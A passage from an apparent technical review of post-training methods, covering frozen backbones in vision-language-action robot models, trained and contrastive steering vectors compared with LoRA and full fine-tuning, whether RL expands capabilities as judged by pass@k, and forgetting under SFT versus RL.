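The clearest failure of freezing pretrained weights comes from robotics. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the company Physical Intelligence turned a vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, into a robot controller. They added an action expert to the pretrained model, or backbone. The action expert is a smaller set of new weights that reads the backbone's activations through attention and outputs continuous movements.

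The simplest way to keep the backbone's knowledge is to freeze it and train only the action expert. Driess and colleagues found that this didn't work for putting household items in a drawer or for folding shirts. They report 0% performance in one part of their paper and call the performance low in another. They explain that vision-language models are pretrained without robot data, so their frozen activations lack information that the expert needs.

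Training everything together seems to damage the backbone's pretrained knowledge, because the action expert starts with random weights and sends its gradients into the backbone. One model trained this way was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

Their solution, knowledge insulation, blocks those gradients but doesn't freeze the backbone. The backbone learns to predict robot movements as discrete tokens, much as it learned to predict words, and also trains on ordinary image and text data. The action expert learns continuous movements from the backbone's activations without altering the backbone. On a table-clearing task, the earlier model trained only through the expert's gradients needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. The advantage was less clear on DROID, a public robot benchmark, where the new method scored 0.55 and the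 two earlier models 0.49 and 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

Including general image and text data in training also helped. When Driess and colleagues did this but let the expert's gradients through to the backbone, the model could still follow instructions well on some tasks. The backbone's training data seems to matter about as much as which gradients reach it.

*MAPS* (2025) reports a similar result from a different robot model. Freezing the language backbone reduced scores to near zero on one simulated benchmark, SimplerEnv, and by up to 60% on another, LIBERO. Freezing the vision encoder generally helped, and training only the later language layers raised performance in unfamiliar settings by 1 to 3%. Freezing some sets of layers raised scores on one benchmark and lowered them on another. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for laboratory robots, uses knowledge insulation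 because the action expert's gradients would otherwise weaken the backbone's ability to follow instructions and recognise rare instruments.

These results don't directly apply to LoRA. An adapter sits inside the frozen model's layers and can change the activations at every step, whereas the action expert could only read them. None of the baselines Driess and colleagues list put adapters inside the backbone, so we don't know whether LoRA would have made the frozen version work. Meta's Llama 3.2 also put new image layers inside a frozen language model, and the model still only had to produce text, which is easier than producing actions.

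## Steering a frozen model through its activations

A constant steering vector is even more restricted than a rank-1 adapter, because its effect on a layer's output can't vary with the input. But vectors trained with RL, or trained to imitate a model that has been through RL, recover most of the gain from training all the weights. They recover less of it when the model they imitate is very different from the frozen one. Vectors computed from contrasting examples can lower scores on unrelated tests, even though the weights are unchanged.

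### Computed and trained vectors

Contrastive vectors need no training because each is the average difference between a model's activations on opposing examples. This average is computed without measuring how adding the vector changes the model's behavior, so the developer has to find a suitable layer and strength by trial and error.

A trained vector starts at zero or at small random values, and gradient descent adjusts it to improve an objective, such as reward in RL or agreement with a teacher model in distillation. The gradient passes back through the later layers, so each update depends on what those layers do to the vector.

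### RL with nothing but vectors

The result for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, described earlier, was one of eight comparisons between vectors and full fine-tuning by Sinii and colleagues. They also trained rank-4 adapters. These are the accuracies for the other seven, each tested on 500 problems:

| Model | Training and test problems | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
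| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

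The vectors were never more than 7 points below full fine-tuning. On MATH, the vectors and LoRA both beat it by 7 to 9 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sinii and colleagues attribute such cases to the regularising effect of training so few parameters. But full fine-tuning could have represented nearly the same solutions, and they tried only a narrow range of settings, so the full run may have been badly tuned. They also claim that LoRA always closes the gap the vectors leave, but with Llama-3.1-8B it ended 2 to 3 points below full fine-tuning.

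*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on harder problems. With vectors at every layer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8% with vectors and 26.4% with full fine-tuning.

The size of these gains depends on how the untrained models choose their tokens. They scored 14.3% (Qwen) and 11.7% (Llama) when they sampled from their own probabilities, as in training, and 24.8% and 21.5% when they always took the most probable token. Changing the decoding setting, without any training, therefore gives about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning for Qwen and two thirds for Llama. Part of the gain from RL, whether it trained the vectors or the weights, probably came from making the models choose likely tokens more consistently.

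The same study trained single vectors at one layer at a time. The best ones brought Qwen to about 40% accuracy. A vector at the last layer brought it to 29.4%, with roughly half the gain from full fine-tuning, mainly by making the model start its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of this vector's gain. Since one added word produced most of the gain, the model evidently had the ability already, and the vector made it more likely to show it. For Llama, the last-layer vector favoured the word "Step" and helped much less.

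Vectors trained on one model often worked in a closely related model. Those trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors, but only 38% of the gain carried over in the opposite direction. Some transfers were harmful, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at maths. Where transfer works, the later training must have preserved much of the structure that the vectors rely on.

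### Imitating a teacher

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL and then trained vectors to imitate them, much as Zhu, Alur and Kang did with tiny adapters. This tests whether vectors can reproduce the gain from RL, separately from whether RL would have found those vectors. The team tested five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science questions, programming and instruction following. By default, they added one vector at the end of each layer from 5 to 20. On Qwen3-4B, that makes 16 × 2,560 = 40,960 trained numbers, or about one for every 100,000 weights in the model.

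In on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own answers, LoRA and full training performed about equally well. The vectors recovered over 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks. They did about as well in off-policy distillation, where the student trains on the teacher's answers.

The off-policy distillation in the second result is SFT on the teacher's answers. SFT worked poorly with very small updates in the TinyLoRA experiments, but here the teacher was an RL-tuned version of the student. How well SFT works with a small update therefore seems to depend on where the answers come from.

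Cai and colleagues tested this with more distant teachers. They trained students on maths solutions by Qwen3-32B, and on others by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. When the teacher's outputs were close to the student's, full training, LoRA and vectors scored about the same. As the outputs diverged, full training scored highest, followed by LoRA and then vectors. Vector training collapsed with some of the teachers that had not been produced by RL on the student.

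Their explanation is that matching a distant teacher requires corrections that vary with the input, which LoRA can make in only a few directions and a fixed vector can't make at all.

This is plausible, but two other things could produce the same ranking. The first is the learning rate. For off-policy distillation, Cai and colleagues list a lower rate for a rank-8 adapter (10⁻⁵) than for full training (5 × 10⁻⁵), but Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the learning rate of full training. LoRA may have come second partly because its rate was far too low.

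The second is storage. The two datasets from distant teachers contain more than 1.4 million and 3.2 million solutions. At 2 bits each, 40,960 parameters hold about 82,000 bits, enough to memorise fewer than 200 answers of 500 bits each. Even if a fixed correction were otherwise adequate, vectors would reach their storage limit long before the other methods.

Several different vectors can work for the same model. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, making each one perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. On a science test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth 62.0%. Finding one vector that works therefore doesn't show that the model's reasoning ability is located only there.

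However, the vectors all lie mostly outside the directions in which the base model's activations vary most. On science topics, the highest-variance 10% of directions contained only 1% to 2% of a vector's squared length, compared with about 10% for a random vector. Vectors confined to the highest-variance 30% of directions did not recover the gain. Similarly, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that RL's weight updates lie mostly outside a weight matrix's principal directions, although those need not be the directions in which activations vary most.

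Cai and colleagues then found that in ordinary RL runs, activations moved into these strong directions before training collapsed. Removing the part of the gradient along these directions whenever the movement became too large kept training stable for 2,000 steps. Staying near the base model's activation pattern may therefore help RL rather than limit it. But these tests included learning rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, 10 to 100 times the rate they list for full RL training, so the method may matter less at a conventional rate.

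### Why a fixed offset fails near the output

After its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix U to get a score for every possible next token. Leaving aside the normalisation before this step, a steering vector v at the last layer changes the scores to

U(h + v) = Uh + Uv.

The term Uv is the same at every position in every answer. If it adds 2 to the score of "Wait", it multiplies the odds of "Wait" against any token with an unchanged score by e², or about 7.4. This may help at the end of a doubtful step, but the same increase applies in the middle of a calculation.

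Adding the same vector at an earlier layer shifts later layers' activations by different amounts for different inputs, even though the weights don't change. Suppose an MLP unit in a later layer outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, and the vector raises its input by 1. The output stays at zero for a token where the input was −3, but rises from 0.5 to 1.5 for a token where it was 0.5.

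Experiments by Cai and colleagues fit this account. They trained one layer at a time. Training all of a layer's weights, or a LoRA adapter on them, worked at every depth they tested. Training a fixed vector worked at low and middle layers, but near the output, further training soon made little difference. The gradients reaching late vectors were about as large as those reaching early ones, so a weak training signal wasn't the cause. The late vectors made words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" more likely, and these are useful only at certain points in an answer.

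To let the strength vary, they replaced the vector with

h' = h + Bσ(Ah).

At rank 1, B is a single fixed direction, as before. A turns the token's activations into one number, and σ converts that number into a strength, typically between 0 and 1. This gate improved results at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not, so the extra parameters probably don't explain the improvement. Near the output, most strengths were close to 0 or 1, so the gate worked much like a switch. Rank-16 gates brought performance close to that of full training.

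The pretrained weights outside the chosen layer were frozen in all these comparisons, and the gated version left that layer's weights frozen too. The poor results near the output therefore came from the form of the added correction, and a slightly more flexible one removed most of the problem.

Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector seems to have avoided most of this problem because "To" is a likely first word of an answer but is unlikely almost everywhere else, and multiplying a tiny probability by a constant usually leaves it tiny. But adding "Step" to Llama's prompt still worked better than the last-layer vector when the model always chose the most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbed later tokens, which a word in the prompt does not do directly.

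### Image and video generators

The same question arises for image generators, which start from random noise and refine it into an image over a series of steps. RL can teach them to write legible text or place the right objects in a scene. These skills depend on the prompt, so a constant vector might seem unable to produce them.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, took public models from before and after RL and trained vectors to make the first imitate the second. The training did not use the reward. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), the vectors had 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA adapter that RL had trained. They could differ between early and late steps, but were the same for every prompt. For comparison, Meral and colleagues also computed vectors by averaging the differences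 between the two models' activations. The last two rows are video generators:

| Base model | What RL rewarded | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | Human preference, no KL penalty | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and layout | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
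| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference, second measure | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | Human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2-5B | Rule-based visual tasks | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The percentages are shares of the reward gain from RL. A share can exceed 100% because the vectors were trained to match the tuned model's predictions, and the remaining mismatches can raise the reward as well as lower it. In two of the eight cases, RL had trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and the vectors still recovered 96.3% and 89.8% of the gain.

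For legible text, training recovered over four times as much as averaging did, so a weak result from an averaged vector is poor evidence that steering can't produce a behaviour. Meral and colleagues also trained vectors directly with RL on SD3.5-M. These recovered 103.6% of the original gain for human preference and 104.6% for legible text.

The vectors did worse after SFT on new subjects. They recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness for six fictional people, and 73% to 95% for four public adapters trained with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator to draw a particular person or object. A LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters did better, though such an adapter had shown no clear advantage after RL. This difference supports Cai and colleagues' explanation more directly than their own comparison of teachers does, because the two methods had equal storage capacity. It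 suggests that input-dependent corrections matter more when the training data contain something the model couldn't previously produce.

The pattern matches what Cai and colleagues found, but the mechanism may differ in language models. In SD3.5-M, image tokens and text tokens attend to each other, and the vectors work largely by changing the information that image tokens receive from text tokens. When Meral and colleagues gave the image tokens the unsteered text information instead, only 20.5% of the gain in legible text remained.

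Their analysis of one attention head explains how a constant can have a different effect on each image token. Suppose a token gives a share m of its attention to the text, and steering shifts all the text keys (the vectors that determine how much attention each text token attracts) by δ. If nothing else changes, the new share m' satisfies

m'/(1 − m') = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ/√d),

where q is the image token's query and d the length of q. For m = 0.2, an exponent of 1 raises the share to about 0.40, and an exponent of −1 lowers it to about 0.08. The same shift therefore makes some image tokens read more from the text and others less.

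In a language model, every token normally receives the same vector. If all the keys shifted by the same δ, the factor would apply to every term and cancel, so this route is probably weaker in language models. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector added before the final block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked mainly through that block's MLP and by directly changing the output scores, with little change in attention.

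The image results make it more believable that a constant shift can capture RL gains, but the language experiments are better evidence about language models. Those experiments don't cover long tasks with tools, where a model has to act on the results of many earlier steps.

The vectors also reproduced a side effect of RL, a loss of image diversity, even though they left the pretrained weights unchanged. RL for human preference had reduced the diversity of SD3.5-M's images for a given prompt to 0.517 of its original level, and the vectors reduced it to 0.522.

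### What contrastive steering costs

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how strongly contrastive vectors can change a language model before it loses too much ability. Raj tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

For each case, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect. The strength then had to give the largest change in behaviour without exceeding a limit on lost accuracy on any of three tests: MMLU, a set of science questions and a test of common sense. Finally, Raj checked the chosen setting on new questions, where it had to change the behaviour and stay within the limit again:

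| Permitted loss | Cases with any steering | Cases that passed both checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With a 1-point limit, not steering was the best permitted choice in 32 of the 56 cases, so the 37.5% applies only to the remaining 24. In 23 of those, the change in behaviour persisted on new questions, and the failures were usually in capability.

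The 1-point figure may overstate the harm from steering. A setting passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal chances of improvement and harm. The true loss is zero, but the interval extends about 1.1 points below the measured change, so this harmless setting would fail a 1-point limit more often than not on that test alone. Raj acknowledges the problem. This uncertainty matters much less at the 3-point limit, where over a quarter of the steered cases still failed at least one check.

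Steering that passed the three tests could still damage other abilities. With the settings chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. Each case used only 64 problems, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56, but the average is stronger evidence of a loss than most of the individual cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, which means the models predicted the text less well, and it rose more with stronger steering.

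Contrastive steering didn't always produce the intended behaviour in free text either. Raj had chosen the vectors using pairs of fixed answers. When the models wrote their own answers, another language model scored them for hallucination from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering meant to reduce hallucination slightly increased it. Some of Llama 3.1's steered answers hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens.

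Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The main task was to make a model express one of 500 concepts in its answers. They measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, maths, instruction following, safety, bias and truthfulness. On both models, no activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing greater side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

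Trained interventions generally had a better trade-off than those computed without optimisation, but they still had side effects. On the 9B model, one trained method, whose strength varied by token, raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 after scaling. These averages depend on how much weight each measure gets, so a developer who cares mainly about maths could rank the methods differently.

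The choice of layer may also have put steering at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both models for methods that act at a single layer. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers, so layer 20 is closer to the output than any layer Raj's procedure selected. In the 9B model, which has 42 layers, layer 20 is near the middle, and prompting still performed better than steering.

Prompting also leaves all the weights frozen, so its advantage over steering is not a reason to train them. Steering caused the loss of ability by changing the activations, and a developer can restore that ability by removing the vector.

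## Whether post-trained models can do what their base models cannot

If post-training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, small updates should be enough, and freezing the pretrained weights should do little harm. This is mostly what RL does on maths. It makes models succeed more often on the first try, but their base models solve more problems when both get hundreds of tries. This limit appears even when RL can change every weight, so freezing can't be its cause. Some studies of models that use search tools report that RL adds new abilities, though their evidence is weaker than their conclusions suggest.

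### Hundreds of tries for the base model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL with a right-or-wrong reward. For maths, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to their RL-trained versions on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to the AIME. They ran similar tests on programming and on maths problems with images, where RL had started from models that were already post-trained.

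With one try per problem, the RL models did better than their base models. Once the number of tries reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32B base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 tries. Even RL models known for strong AIME results, which led by nearly 30 points with one try, fell behind as the number of tries grew. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) steadily fell.

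A simplified example shows how RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@128. Suppose a base model solves each of 90 problems 5% of the time and never solves another 10. After RL, it solves each of 75 problems 60% of the time and never solves the other 25. Its pass@1 has risen from 4.5% to 45%, but its pass@128 has fallen from about 90% to 75%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a 7B model on Minerva. After RL, the number of problems it solved nearly every time rose, and so did the number it never solved.

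With hundreds of tries, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, and the base models overtook the RL models there too.

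RL also makes a model's answers less varied, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the lower pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved only slightly and stayed below the base model's.

They go further and claim that the base model already contains all the reasoning that the RL model uses. The evidence for this is weaker. They generated 16 RL answers to each of two AIME problems and found that the base model gave these answers low perplexity, meaning that it assigned their tokens high probability on average. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, it can hide a single unlikely step. If a 1,000-token answer contains one decisive step that the base model would take only once in a million tries, that step raises the perplexity by just 1.4%. The test shows that the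 RL answers were written in a style the base model is likely to produce, but it could easily miss a new idea.

Distillation did raise the limit on what the model could solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at both small and large k. A model that starts from the same pretrained weights can evidently learn to solve more problems if its training data contain such solutions.

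### Longer training and search tools

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would let a model exceed its base model's abilities. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, argues that it would. It reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL for more than 2,000 steps beat its starting model over a wide range of k, and solved some problems on which the starting model failed on every attempt.

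RL might also add more when a model has to act in several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* with a model that could search a small set of documents. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds with up to T searches per try. They were most interested in "bridge" questions, such as "What nationality is this film's director?", where the model needs the result of one search (the director's name) to write the next.

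They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 200 questions, and trained a second copy with SFT on worked examples for the same questions. The table gives the number of test questions, out of 100 of each kind, that each model solved at least once in 64 tries, with up to five searches per try on the search questions:

| Questions | Before training | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
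|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model to solve new problems. The bridge-question result is too small to support this alone. If each of the six questions that changed were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as the observed 5 to 1 would happen about 22% of the time. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier solved 78 questions, only one more than the untrained model. Pooling the comparison and bridge questions gives 10 gained and 2 lost, a split at least as uneven as would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so a small real effect is plausible. The advantage over SFT on bridge questions is clearer, with 9 solved only by the RL model and 1 only by the SFT model.

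It is also odd that RL didn't improve the first-try success rate on bridge questions, since that is what the reward measures. The untrained model succeeded 36.3% of the time and the RL model 33.5%.

Even a real gain at k = 64 could come from RL making rare successes more common. If RL raises the success rate on a question from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries rises from 27% to 96%. The question then looks newly solvable, although the model could already solve it occasionally. Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is similar. They think RL shifted probability among strategies the model already had.

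The gap is much larger in *KARL* (2026), which describes a search model that Databricks trained from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. One test scores reports on 65 biomedical questions by how many of the expected facts each report contains. Three rounds of RL on this kind of task raised the average score from 66.0 to 85.0. On average, the better of two reports from the trained model also scored higher than the best of sixteen from the untrained model.

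This is harder to explain as a small increase in reliability, because the base model would need to gain a lot from further tries to catch up. But sixteen tries is far fewer than the hundreds that some base models needed in Yue and colleagues' tests. The scoring also gives partial credit, so a model that learned to write more complete reports would score higher on every try, even if the base model could have found each fact. The average scores therefore don't fully support the paper's statement that the trained model solves in two tries problems the base model can't solve in sixteen.

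*KARL* also reports that, in a separate RL run on questions with short answers, the model went on to solve 37.2% of the questions it had previously failed in all sixteen tries. The run did not train on those questions. But some of this change would have happened without training. A model with a 5% success rate on a question fails all sixteen tries 44% of the time, and then has a 56% chance of at least one success in the next sixteen. A second batch of tries from the model before RL would have shown how much of the improvement was luck.

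### Different models with the same pass@k

Pass@k depends only on how often a model is right, so a model that can solve a problem in five ways scores the same as one that can solve it in only one way, if both are right equally often.

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems, either with GRPO or with SFT on the shortest correct answer out of eight that the model had written itself. The model gave fewer different answers to each problem after GRPO and more after SFT. Yet pass@32 was 96.9% for GRPO and 97.2% for SFT, a difference well within the margin of error.

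GRPO also made the model more accurate, and a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers. Rath and colleagues therefore looked only at correct solutions. Among these, the share of three-word sequences that were unique was about 15% lower after GRPO than after SFT. This measures wording, so it doesn't prove that the model lost whole methods of solving problems, but it does show a change that pass@k did not capture.

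They also tested both models on 100 hard competition problems, and neither beat the model it started from. GRPO scored 0.7 points below the starting model at k = 1 and 3.7 points below at k = 16, both within the margin of error. SFT scored about 3 points below on the first try, which was outside the margin of error. Both models were trained on school maths, which is a poor way to learn competition maths, so this result is weak evidence about RL on harder problems. It mainly shows why a comparison of two training methods should include the starting model, since GRPO's first-try lead over SFT could otherwise be mistaken for a gain in ability.

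Results at large k are also hard to interpret. A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited tries it would eventually solve every problem. Zhai and colleagues formally define an agent's abilities as what it can solve with unlimited tries, and by that definition RL could hardly ever add an ability. Saying that a model "can" solve a problem is therefore useful only if the number of tries is specified.

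### Having the parts of a solution

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of RL depends on whether, before training, the model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of tries and whether it can carry out each step of the solution when told exactly what to do. Qu scores this second ability by the model's success rate on its weakest step.

If a model can already do the steps of a task and combine them, reinforcement learning (RL) should mostly make its existing solutions more frequent. If it can do the steps but almost never combines them, it has to learn the combination, and RL can help only if a full solution appears during training. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first, such as supervised fine-tuning.

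Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying G and then F to 48213 gives 78213 and then 82137. Each test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu used SFT to teach three small models different parts of the task, then gave them all the same RL training. The table shows pass@64 before and after RL:

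| Taught by SFT | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 mixed sequences | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed sequences | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed sequences | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

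All the models in the third row could do F and G almost perfectly, but two of the three learned nothing from RL until they were given a hundred examples of mixed sequences. RL then raised their pass@64 as well as their pass@1, which Yue and colleagues' account would not predict.

Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before RL, so it seems not to have learned the combination from nothing. That is roughly one success in 20,000 answers. At that rate, its score of zero on the test problems was to be expected, since it had only 9,600 tries (64 on each of 150 problems). After RL, it solved about half of the test problems, most of them on nearly every try.

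This could be called sharpening, because the model already had a tiny chance of succeeding. In practice, it gained an ability. A formula in *KARL* shows how far sharpening could go in principle. If RL maximises the reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, the ideal result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which turns one success in 20,000 into roughly an even chance. A starting probability of zero stays at zero. Real training can do worse than the formula because the model may never sample the rare correct answer, but it can also do better because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a success on one can improve its performance on others. Gemma's few successes evidently helped it with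 problems it hadn't seen.

The experiment gives less support to Qu's second property. After learning F and 300 mixed sequences, the models still scored almost zero on G alone, but they used G correctly inside some sequences and improved with RL. Improvement was better predicted by whether a model ever produced a full solution, and Qu acknowledges that component scores haven't yet been shown to make that prediction more accurate. The experiment also used a toy task, and real maths problems rarely split so neatly into known steps.

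### Whether freezing causes the limit

Rath and colleagues trained every weight and still found no gain on hard problems. The limit that Yue and colleagues found on maths almost certainly also appeared in models with every weight trained, because they took most of their maths models from SimpleRL-Zoo, the project whose results Morris and colleagues used as their full-training baseline.

A KL penalty also doesn't explain why the base models overtook the trained ones. *DAPO* (2025) describes an RL method that omits the penalty, on the grounds that a reasoning model's outputs may need to differ greatly from the starting model's. A model trained this way was still overtaken by its base model. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty to their own training, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply.

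A lack of exploration is a more likely cause, since a model learns nothing from a problem during RL when every sampled answer is wrong. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but not enough to match the base model. The lack of exploration was more extreme in Qu's two failed models, and a few more examples fixed it.

Weights that are free to change can still stay close to their pretrained values, and RL uses small learning rates. RL might therefore find more if it moved the weights further. Yue and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this from training longer on the same problems, since pass@256 kept falling as training went on, but the *ProRL* result suggests that longer training can help.

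There is also some evidence that a model can gain abilities while its pretrained weights stay frozen. Zhai and colleagues used a rank-16 LoRA adapter with about 40 million parameters for their RL run, so if the gain on search questions is real, an adapter produced it. *KARL*'s description of its RL method doesn't specify which weights it updates, and Qu doesn't say whether RL trained an adapter or the whole model, so we can't tell whether an adapter could have achieved the larger gains in those papers.

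For distillation, the earlier SFT results suggest that a large enough adapter could learn most of what full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines found nearly equal loss for the two methods on long reasoning examples, which are similar to the data that enabled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to outperform its base model. But that comparison didn't include pass@k.

Learning to combine existing skills may not require much storage either, since Gemma started from only a few successes. Storage is more likely to matter when a model lacks the component skills or facts and must learn them from a lot of text, as in the continued pretraining where adapters performed worse.

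Most of the evidence that adapters and steering vectors match full training in RL comes from accuracy on a single try. No study in this section trained an adapter and all the weights from the same starting model and compared the two at large k. An adapter that matches full training on a single try could still solve fewer problems in 256 tries, or it could solve more if it kept more of the base model's variety.

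## What models forget when their weights are trained further

In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that RL from human preferences had lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". OpenAI reduced it by also training the model to predict text from its pretraining data during RL.

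Later experiments suggest that SFT usually causes much more forgetting than RL. Freezing the pretrained weights doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, because an adapter also changes how the model handles old tasks. Some apparent forgetting is reversible.

### Forgetting under SFT and RL

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with SFT and RL at different settings, then measured the models' earlier abilities on six unrelated tests, which covered areas including common sense, knowledge and programming. RL used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT on maths and chemistry, stronger models wrote the example answers.

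They compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old tasks. With RL, the old scores stayed almost level as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most steeply in maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. Larger models had the same problem, since SFT on chemistry gave a similar trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges, from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL. In many comparisons of released models, the learning rates don't overlap.

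*Retaining by Doing* reports a similar gap on other tasks. The study trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the change in points on the trained task and the average change on the others, which included maths and safety tests:

| Model | Trained on | SFT: trained task | SFT: other tasks | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks |
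|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
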